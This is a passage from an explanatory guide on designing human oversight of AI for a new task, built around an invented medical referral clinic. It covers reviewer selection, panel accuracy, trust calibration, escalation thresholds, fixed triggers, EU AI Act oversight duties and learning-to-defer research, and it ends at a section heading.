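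It is safer to match people to the individual judgements the task requires. In the referral example, the clinic might need someone to read chest scans, someone to tell whether a breathless patient is getting worse, and someone to predict who will still be ill in a year. A radiologist who regularly sees biopsy results has had feedback on reading scans, and an emergency doctor finds out within hours whether a breathless patient got worse. Perhaps nobody has had useful feedback on predicting who will still be ill in a year, in which case the clinic has no expert for that judgement, regardless of the candidates' titles.

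The clinic can also ask candidates which parts of the task they would pass to a colleague. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers and weather forecasters usually resist giving opinions outside their competence, which they attribute to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. A candidate who would keep every part of the task may have had little of either. Recommendations from colleagues can separate experienced people from beginners, but they don't show that the experienced people would judge unfamiliar cases better than the AI.

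Blind tests on fresh cases give better evidence, and a clinic that has already tested the AI this way can use the experts' answers to compare the experts too. Twenty cases are enough to detect only large differences between them. An expert who is right 60% of the time has about an 11% chance of scoring at least as well as one who is right 80% of the time, and the chance rises to nearly 30% for an expert who is right 70% of the time. The bail study is a reason to keep recording results after the test, since the few judges who improved on the algorithm would have been hard to identify without a record of their overrides.

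In daily work, as in the blind test, reviewers should answer before they see the AI's output. Even an irrelevant number can pull a judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. If one group is first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another is asked the same about $30,000, Kahneman and Klein would expect the groups' estimates of the average price to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. People affected by an anchor confidently deny that it influenced them, so a specialist's claim to have ignored the AI's answer is weak evidence that they did.

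Each reviewer can record an answer, a probability and the deciding finding before seeing the AI's output, then revise if necessary. The clinic should keep both versions. The first answers build the missing record of human performance, and comparing them with the revised ones shows whether seeing the AI's output helps. Answering first takes longer than glancing at a recommendation and agreeing with it, but it gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

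### How much a panel adds

The majority vote of several independent reviewers can be more accurate than any one of them. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. But when reviewers do worse than chance, the majority is less accurate than a single reviewer. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the new disease resembles a harmless one, the majority of three is right in 35.2% of cases.

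Doctors who trained together also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of cases a symptom means something different from what all the reviewers learned at medical school, so they all get those cases wrong. To be right in 80% of all cases, each reviewer must be right in eight-ninths of the remaining ones. If their mistakes in those remaining cases are independent, a majority vote of three reviewers is right in 86.9% of all cases. Adding more reviewers with the same training can't raise the panel's accuracy above 90%.

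| Share of cases that mislead every reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In all of these cases, each reviewer alone is right 80% of the time. In the last row, they all make the same mistakes, so the panel is no more accurate than one reviewer. Reviewers who always agree may have learned the same rule. A clinic that can afford three reviewers may therefore do better to choose people who have different specialties or access to different information, even if one of them is slightly less accurate alone.

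Panels also use up the review budget. In the invented clinic, 200 reviews a month are enough for panels of three on only 66 cases. If the AI and each specialist are right 80% of the time and the specialists' mistakes are unrelated, the panels cost 198 units and prevent about six errors, worth about 317 units. Having one specialist review each of 200 cases costs 200 units and prevents no errors on balance. But if a tenth of the cases mislead every specialist, the panels save only about 228 units, slightly more than they cost. If each specialist is right 95% of the time, single reviews are much better, preventing about 30 errors a month compared with about 13 for panels whose members make unrelated mistakes. Panels are most useful when no single member is clearly more accurate than the AI.

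Reviewers should record their answers separately before discussing them, since people who hear a senior colleague first may drop their doubts. For decisions about the task as a whole, such as which signs should lead to a referral, Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem. The group describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they read them out in turn, starting with the leader. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain.

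### Learning how far to believe the AI's confidence

After reviewers record their own answers, they must decide how much weight to give an AI answer with a stated confidence of 90%. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this from experience. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI thought had more dots and how confident it was, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help. Participants learned immediately after each trial whether they had judged correctly.

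The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was distorted in three of them. It was overconfident in one group, underconfident in another, and more likely to be wrong when it was more confident in a third. The fourth group had a standard version of the AI.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
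| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to adjust for overconfidence and underconfidence. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the group that faced it never learned to adjust properly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was simpler than most expert work because participants had no independent way to check the AI's answers.

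Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers, a person's baseline trust b and the weight w that the person gives to stated confidence. If the AI claims confidence c, the person believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

After each trial, the person adjusts both b and w based on the difference g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. At the average starting values (b = 0.60 and w = 0.69), a person takes a claim of 90% to mean about 89%. If the AI is then wrong, the difference is −0.89. At the average learning rates of the group with the overconfident AI, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, and the person takes the next claim of 90% to mean about 82%.

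When nobody finds out whether the AI was right, g is missing and these equations leave b and w unchanged, so a reviewer who starts out believing the AI's 90% could go on believing it through hundreds of cases. Li and Steyvers did not test this, but they say learning would probably be harder if reviewers found out the truth late or never. If the clinic tests only referred patients, reviewers get feedback on only those cases. They can learn to doubt the AI when it recommends a referral, but they get no evidence about how often it is wrong when it advises against one.

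Reviewers don't start a new task with neutral beliefs about the AI either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. For every 10 percentage points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. They also revised their estimates about half as much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. For example, if a reviewer expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, gives that expectation the weight of ten past cases, and then sees the AI get five of ten new cases right, the estimate should fall to 65%. A reviewer who updates half as much would lower it only to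 72.5%.

In the referral example, reviewers who have seen the AI do well on an established lung disease will probably trust it too much on the new one, and they may be slow to correct this even when results arrive. The clinic can give them better evidence by ordering the confirmatory test for a random sample of patients, whatever the AI and the specialist concluded. It can then show reviewers each result alongside the AI's original confidence and their own first answer.

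## Choosing who does what at the start

Once the referral clinic has found suitable specialists, it has to decide when they see the AI's answer, what they can change, and what happens if nobody responds. Because the task is unprecedented, the clinic can't compare arrangements on past cases, so it has to choose one first and measure the results afterwards. A good starting arrangement limits the harm if the AI or the specialists judge poorly, and produces records the clinic can use to detect the problem.

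### Five ways to divide the work

The most cautious arrangement leaves the decision to a person, who may consult the AI. For example, a specialist examines the patient, forms an opinion, and perhaps asks the AI what else could cause the rash. This suits tasks with few cases and severe consequences, because no decision rests on an untested system alone. But it uses the most expert time, and if specialists consult the AI only when they are unsure, the clinic learns how it performs on difficult cases but not on ordinary ones.

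Alternatively, the specialist and the AI can judge the same patient separately and then resolve any differences. This suits a task where nobody knows which of them is better, because their disagreements are informative even before the true answers are known. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 32% of patients, their error rates add up to at least 32%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 16% or more. Agreement is less informative, since both may be making the same mistakes.

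An AI can also gather the information and draft a recommendation, which a person then edits and approves. This saves expert time and suits a new task if collecting the information is familiar work. But the draft determines what the person sees. A specialist may notice a wrong conclusion but is much less likely to notice that the AI never asked about something, such as travel, because the draft will look complete without it.

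Letting the AI act unless a person vetoes the action takes the least expert time. It suits tasks where actions are easy to undo and mistakes become visible before they do harm, but these conditions are hard to guarantee for a new task. In the referral example, a veto could also prevent only unnecessary referrals. If the AI wrongly advised against a referral, the specialist would have nothing to cancel, and a sick patient would stay at home without being referred.

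Finally, the clinic can split the task into familiar and unfamiliar parts. The AI might read blood counts, which it has done many times for other diseases, while a specialist judges what the counts mean for this one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the AI collects all the relevant findings for 95% of patients and a busy specialist does so for 90%. Given complete findings, the specialist reaches the right conclusion 85% of the time and the AI 70%. If incomplete findings always lead to a wrong answer, the AI alone is right about 66.5% of patients, the specialist alone about 76.5%, and the two together about 81%. But if a decisive detail is lost in the handover for one patient in ten, the two together are right about only 73%, and the specialist would do better alone. Splitting therefore suits tasks where the parts are easy to separate and the specialist can go back to the original information.

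### How much influence the person has

People say that all of these arrangements have a human in the loop, but the arrangements give that human very different amounts of influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source for an answer, and here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if the person's answer can change which results remain possible, and stopping the program does not count as a result.

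| Class | Real questions to the person | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the machine | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final output | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver helps decide when to travel, where to stop and what to optimise |

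Under this scheme, a veto is trivial monitoring. A specialist who edits and approves a draft is taking an endpoint action, but one who can only accept or reject it is doing something closer to monitoring. Having a specialist reconcile separate judgements at the end also leads to one final human answer. The interaction is involved if the specialist questions the AI repeatedly, or if the specialist's findings feed into the AI's later work on the same patient.

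The mathematics leaves out some human limits. A planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions about preferences or show one list with a route for every combination of answers. Both methods can produce the same result, but a driver who can manage 20 questions can't manage a list of 2²⁰ entries, which is more than a million.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. They admit that many small exchanges can still have little effect on the output, and that people tire or let their biases accumulate. They focus on preventing harm rather than on average accuracy. Giving a person more influence improves accuracy only if that person has something to contribute, and we can't assume this for a new disease.

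Their example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The operator could brake or take the wheel, but had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, failed to classify her correctly, and warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive operator might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but the arrangement relied on someone staying alert with nothing to do. The operator, not the company, faced criminal and civil liability.

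More involvement can make responsibility harder to assign. If a specialist signs one final answer, it is clear who approved it. After thirty exchanges between the specialist and the AI, the record shows more about how they reached the decision, but it may be impossible to tell which exchange caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. For a new task, the clinic probably needs the fuller record more, because it is still learning where mistakes come from. It can still make one specialist accountable for the final decision, as long as that person has the time and authority to change it.

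### Which parts of a task to automate

In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1, a person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, then fewer options, then a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts without asking, and at level 10, it ignores people entirely.

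Levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens when the person does nothing. If an overworked specialist doesn't respond, the AI's action is delayed at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, with any mistakes uncorrected. A new task should therefore start at level 5 or below if waiting is safe. If a patient could die while waiting, the clinic has to decide in advance which default action is safer.

A single level of automation is too crude for a task with several stages. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The clinic could automate most of the gathering while leaving the choice of action to a specialist. Separating the stages doesn't by itself show which ones the AI performs well.

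Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, offered some guidance in 1983 by distinguishing three kinds of human behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour applies a known response to a familiar pattern, such as giving a particular drug for a particular infection. In knowledge-based behaviour, people have no rule that fits, so they reason from their understanding of how something works, as a doctor might when working out why a new disease damages the lungs.

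Cummings complained in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) that engineers had made little progress in dividing roles between people and computers, although they had recognised the problem more than 60 years earlier. To improve on earlier methods, she added expertise and uncertainty to Rasmussen's scheme. Skill-based work is the best candidate for automation if the sensors are good enough. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018) reports her argument that tasks become harder to automate as they move from skills to rules, knowledge and expertise, especially when uncertainty is high. Computers should search and narrow the options, while people apply their knowledge to situations that no rule covers.

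Cummings made this argument before language models could take a medical history and explain a diagnosis, so it is no longer safe to assume that machines can't do knowledge-based work. But uncertainty remains a good reason to involve people. An AI may apply a rule learned from an old disease to a patient with a new one, and a specialist can examine the patient or order a test to check whether the rule still holds. The specialist has this advantage only if the clinic allows time for the examination, because a specialist who reads the AI's summary for thirty seconds will probably rely on familiar rules too.

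### What happens when people and AI decide together

A person and an AI working together may judge less well than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

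| Comparison | Hedges' g for the combination |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| Against the better party, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| Against the better party, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same researchers, who used the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and the combination reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time, and the combination reached 69%, which was below the AI alone. This may be because people who are better at a task also know better when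 to ignore the AI.

The comparison with the better party assumes that someone knows which party is better, and on an unprecedented task nobody does. Choosing between them by coin toss would give an expected accuracy of 64% on the hotel reviews and 77% on the birds, and the combinations did better than that on both. So a combined arrangement can be worth using at first to guard against trusting the wrong party, even if it would be a poor permanent choice. Once results show that one party is clearly better, the clinic has less reason to keep paying for the other.

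The experiments provide less evidence about splitting tasks. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. Results also varied widely between experiments, and about 85% of the measured effects came from choices between fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, did significantly better than those choices, though their average gain of 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find better ways to combine people and AI, not that combining them is a bad idea.

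Feedback may be part of the answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled result and found that only 10 included conditions where participants received feedback on the correct answers. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials and no practice. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

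The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. With feedback, g was 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero. Without feedback, it was −0.31, a clear loss. Berger and colleagues caution that these comparisons are between different studies, and that no experiment deliberately varied the feedback. The finding still matters for a new disease because doctors may not learn the outcome for months, and an AI's explanation could make a wrong answer more persuasive to a specialist who has had no chance to learn how reliable such explanations are. Until outcomes are known, the clinic could show specialists the findings the AI used, but withhold its argument for a conclusion until they have recorded their own conclusions.

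### An AI that takes the history and a physician who decides

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, an experimental medical AI, adapted to interview patients by text without giving them individual medical advice. A second part of the system checked each reply for such advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician could read the full conversation, edit the note and message, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

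Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios with AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians worked under the same restriction as AMIE. The overseeing physicians did not know whether an AI or a clinician had conducted the interview. According to an automated rating, AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study.

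The physicians' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's messages. The overseeing physicians approved the message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of scenarios, the independent physicians thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately. The overseers did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up care. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may be statistical, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse. The overseers had also received no specific training for the task.

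These results support using an AI to gather information, at least for diseases that doctors already know. They give weaker support for relying on a physician's edits to catch a bad draft. AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists. Both groups of clinicians asked about fewer, and a good doctor would not ask about every sign. But an overseer who reads only the conversation cannot find the answer to a question that was never asked. In interviews, overseeing physicians said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. For a new disease, contacting the patient may matter more than being able to edit the note.

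The study used patient actors and text conversations, which leave out much of real practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors. The clinicians in the comparison groups were also doing an unfamiliar job that the researchers had designed around an AI. More importantly for new tasks, the scenarios involved established diseases and had known answers. Vaccaro and colleagues also pooled experiments in which researchers could score everyone's answers. Neither study tested unprecedented tasks, so both can suggest a starting arrangement but not show that it will work.

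### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

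- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. It does not otherwise prescribe a division of work. Chiodo and colleagues read the word "effectively" as meaning that trivial monitoring alone is not enough, and argue that the law should encourage involved interaction. The text can also be read as allowing a person to make one well-informed decision at the end.

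The duty to enable understanding is difficult to meet when a task is new. A provider that has never measured its AI on the new disease can't tell the clinic how often the AI will be wrong. But it can say which diseases and patients it has tested the AI on, and which it hasn't, so that specialists don't mistake an untested use for a proven one.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A referral AI would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device. Organisations that use high-risk systems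 will also have specific duties concerning the competence and training of the people who oversee them.

### The referral clinic's first month

The invented clinic receives 1,000 cases a month, but its specialists can examine only 200. If they could only veto the AI's referrals, they would miss the sick patients it didn't refer. The clinic could instead split the task and have specialists judge some cases separately from the AI. The AI would collect histories and test results for everyone. For a random sample of patients, a specialist would decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two disagreed, a second specialist would examine the patient and make the final decision without knowing who gave which answer.

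The table gives the share of sampled patients who get the right decision, assuming that everyone's mistakes are unrelated.

| AI's accuracy | Each specialist's accuracy | Follow the AI | Follow the first specialist | Second specialist settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 83.2% |

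In the first month, the clinic doesn't know which row describes its situation. When one party is better, following the other gives results 15 or 20 percentage points worse. Using a second specialist to settle disagreements is never more than 0.6 points worse than following the better party, and is usually better. It also takes fewer examinations than a panel of three specialists, because the AI provides one of the three opinions and the second specialist sees only the disputed cases. In the first row, 200 examinations cover about 151 patients and prevent about 14 errors, compared with about six for the panels.

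As with panels, the benefit disappears if both specialists learned the same wrong rule. Their judgements are also less independent of the AI's if they rely on the patient history the AI collected. Specialists should therefore question at least some patients themselves and note anything important the AI missed.

For the other 850 or so patients, the AI's recommendations still take effect without anyone checking them. The clinic can make mistakes among them easier to reverse, for example by having a nurse wait a week and then phone every patient the AI did not refer. If a week's delay could kill someone, it would be safer to let the patients' own doctors decide at first, as they would without the AI, while the clinic records the AI's recommendations and compares them with what happens to the patients.

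## Writing the rules for when the AI must call a person

In its first month, the referral clinic has specialists independently judge a random sample of patients and lets the AI's recommendation stand for most of the rest. Some patients outside the sample also need a specialist, and the clinic has to set the rules for choosing them in advance. If staff decide case by case, they will probably ask for help less often when they are busy, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether the clinic asked too often or too rarely.

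### How likely an error must be to justify a review

A review is worth its cost if it prevents more loss, on average, than it uses up. Let p be the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong, r the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects), L the loss from an uncorrected error, and c the cost of a review. The review prevents an average loss of p × r × L, so the clinic should escalate a case when

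p × r × L > c, which is the same as p > c / (r × L)

In the invented example, an error costs 50 units and a review costs 1. If reviewers catch every error, the AI should call a person when the probability of an error is above 1/50, or 2%. If they catch 60% of errors, that threshold rises to 1/30, or 3.3%. Weaker reviewers should receive fewer cases because each review prevents less harm.

The formula assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do so in a share s of the cases the AI got right, the threshold becomes (c/L + s) / (r + s). At a catch rate of 60%, replacing 5% of right answers with wrong ones raises the threshold from 3.3% to 10.8%, so a clinic that measures only the catch rate will send its specialists too many cases.

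*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can call on a more reliable but still fallible one. After finishing its work, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − c/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right. If a specialist who is right 80% of the time replaces the AI's answer, the threshold is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, so the clinic should escalate when the AI has more than a 22% chance of being wrong. The formula with s gives the same result when r is 0.8 and s is 0.2. Earlier in a task, the agent should escalate slightly more readily, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps. But the rule compares only asking now with never asking, so it ignores the option of getting one more test result first.

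The classic version is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise characters. It lets a machine decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for yes-or-no questions. Let d be the penalty for declining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − d, answers no if it is below d, and declines in between. In the referral example d is 0.02, so the AI would decide alone only when the probability that a patient needs referral is above 98% or below 2%. This matches the earlier 2% threshold because a fixed penalty doesn't account for reviewers who miss errors. The machine only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value.

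### When nobody knows the probability

Chow's rule gives the best decision when the probabilities are known, but *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) points out that they are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. Organisations often instead choose the threshold that would have worked best on past cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using a second model to score how far to trust each of the first model's answers. The researchers calculate the cost of a review by multiplying review time by hourly pay, then tune the threshold on cases kept out of training. A clinic facing a new disease can work out what a specialist's time costs, but it has no past cases with known answers for tuning the threshold.

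*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that using the AI's stated confidence instead raises the expected loss if that confidence is consistently too high or too low. Suppose the AI states 98% confidence in cases it gets right 93% of the time. It will decide those cases alone, at an average loss of 3.5 units each, when a perfect review would have limited the loss to 1 unit. An underconfident AI would send specialists many cases that it almost always gets right.

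Without a record of the AI's past errors, the clinic can still work out how sure it must be that the AI is accurate before skipping review. Suppose the AI's error rate is either 1% or 20%, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If both rates seem equally likely, the average is 10.5%, well above the 3.3% threshold for review. Skipping review makes sense only if the clinic is at least about 88% sure that the rate is 1%. So when errors cost far more than reviews, not knowing the error rate is usually a reason to escalate.

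But this argument applies equally to all 1,000 patients, and the specialists can examine only 200. To choose among patients, the clinic needs signs it can observe before it knows how often the AI is wrong.

### Triggers that need no probability

A fixed trigger is a condition that sends a case to a person no matter how confident the AI is. Software can check most of these conditions from the case or from the action the AI is about to take.

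| Trigger | What the software checks | Invented rule for the referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Whether anyone could undo the action before it did harm | A specialist must approve closing a patient's file |
| Spending limit | The cost of the action and the running total | The AI may order tests worth €100 per patient and €2,000 a day |
| Work outside the stated scope | Whether the case is on a written list of permitted cases | The AI may handle adults who had the current blood test |
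| Disagreement between models | Whether a second model gives a different answer | A specialist decides when the two recommendations differ |
| Novelty alarm | Whether the case is unlike past ones | A specialist sees every patient flagged at the 1% level |

The expected-cost rule helps explain why irreversible actions should have their own trigger. If an uncorrected error costs 50 units, the threshold with perfect reviewers is 2%, and 149 cases without an error would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below that threshold. If the error costs 5,000 units because nobody can undo it, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the same confidence would take about 15,000 error-free cases, or 15 months of the clinic's entire intake. Requiring approval every time is simpler for such actions.

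A spending limit caps the loss. It has to cover the running total as well as each purchase, because an agent that can spend €100 at a time without a total limit can spend any amount. Limits can also cover things other than money, such as how many patients the AI may turn away in a day before someone looks at the pattern.

The scope should list what the AI may do, since nobody can list every unfamiliar case in advance. If the clinic wrote only "do not handle pregnant patients", the AI would still handle the six-year-old nobody thought of. With a list of permitted cases, the child would go to a specialist automatically.

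Google similarly restricted the scope of Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to book tables and appointments. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (2026) reports that Duplex worked only in narrow areas for which Google had trained it deeply. When Google added a new area, experienced operators supervised the calls in real time until the quality was good enough. Even so, in 2019 people started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15% of those the AI started, so they took part in about 36% of calls overall.

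Models can agree on a wrong answer, and a new case can look familiar, so the absence of a disagreement or novelty alarm doesn't justify less human oversight.

Fixed triggers will send specialists some patients the AI has assessed correctly and miss ordinary-looking patients it gets wrong. But the clinic can estimate most of the workload before it starts by counting how many recent patients would have set off each trigger. It needs only the patients' records for this, not the correct answers. If the triggers would have flagged 400 of last month's 1,000 patients, the clinic needs to narrow them, find more reviewers or give the AI less to do.

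### Learning which cases to hand over

Chow's rule compares the AI's confidence with a fixed price. Learned deferral, which becomes possible once a clinic has enough past answers to train it, compares that confidence with a particular person's chance of being right on the case. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set it out, the ideal system defers on case x when

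P(the expert is right | x) ≥ P(the AI's most likely answer is right | x)

If the AI gives a 70% probability that a patient needs referral and the specialist is right about 80% of such patients, the specialist decides. If the AI's probability is 95% and accurate, the AI decides.

The usual training method adds "ask the expert" to the list of answers the model can give. The model assigns each option a share s of its total score, and training minimises

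−log s(correct answer) − m × log s(ask the expert)

where m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The first term raises the score of the correct answer. The second raises the score of asking, but only on cases that the expert got right. When a new case arrives, the system takes whichever option scores highest. Computing this loss requires both the correct answer and the expert's answer for every training case.

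*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reduces the number of expert answers needed to train a deferral rule. Its ten simulated experts labelled images from three standard datasets. On the two datasets with ten classes, each expert always recognised eight classes and always got the other two wrong. A model learned each expert's pattern from a few answers and predicted how the expert would have done on the remaining images, and these predictions were used to train the rule. Accuracy rose from 76.3% for the AI alone to 89.1% on small photographs, with 100 answers per expert, and from 74.8% to 92.9% on traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert.

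The test used a weak AI on purpose, since a strong one would have left little for the experts to add. When each expert knew only two of the ten classes, every version of the method did worse than the AI alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points. The method also needs the correct answer for every training image, which a clinic with a new disease lacks.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no training set. It learns as cases arrive, while experts come and go. It gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to learn about the others. In a test on 100,000 news articles, it chose at random half the time for the first 400 articles, and that share then fell slowly. On the same schedule, about 430 of the referral clinic's first 1,000 patients would get a random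 choice among the possible answers and the available specialists, which no clinic could accept. The clinic could instead randomise only which specialist sees a patient, but it would then learn less about how well the AI performs alone.

Under certain technical assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the system does, on average, than the best fixed rule of the same kind. The limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many. They also tested the system on photographs with added random noise, using real people's labels to which they had added errors. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a rule that sent an image to a random expert whenever the AI's confidence was below 50%. But it sent about 95% of images to an expert, while the simpler rule sent about 55%. The test applied only a small penalty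 for each consultation, and a clinic that can review only 20% of its cases could not use the same policy. The experts' skill and availability also stayed fixed, so the test does not show how well the system performs when they change.

Mou and colleagues designed a system for experts whose reliability changes during the day, for example because they tire. It keeps a running summary of the expert's recent performance and uses it when deciding whether to defer. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling photographs, over sequences of 50 images. Compared with ordinary learned deferral, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying the real people's answers gave similar gains, though the third person's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

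On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, the average AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. In the photograph test, most of the benefit came from what the system had learned in training about the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. A clinic would need many days of records to learn such a pattern. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when an expert has recovered.

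None of these tests closely resembled an unprecedented task. The categories were familiar and the correct answers existed, but information about the experts was scarce or unstable. Mou and colleagues explicitly assume that the task does not change. Most of the experts were simulated, with weaknesses that followed a simple pattern, whereas a new disease may mislead the AI and the specialists about the same patients. The methods could become useful once the clinic has outcomes for many patients. Until then, it could divide patients into a few broad groups and count how often the AI and each specialist are right within each group. With 1,400 reviewed patients by the eighth month, four groups would average 350 patients each.

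### Why routing is hard even with good records

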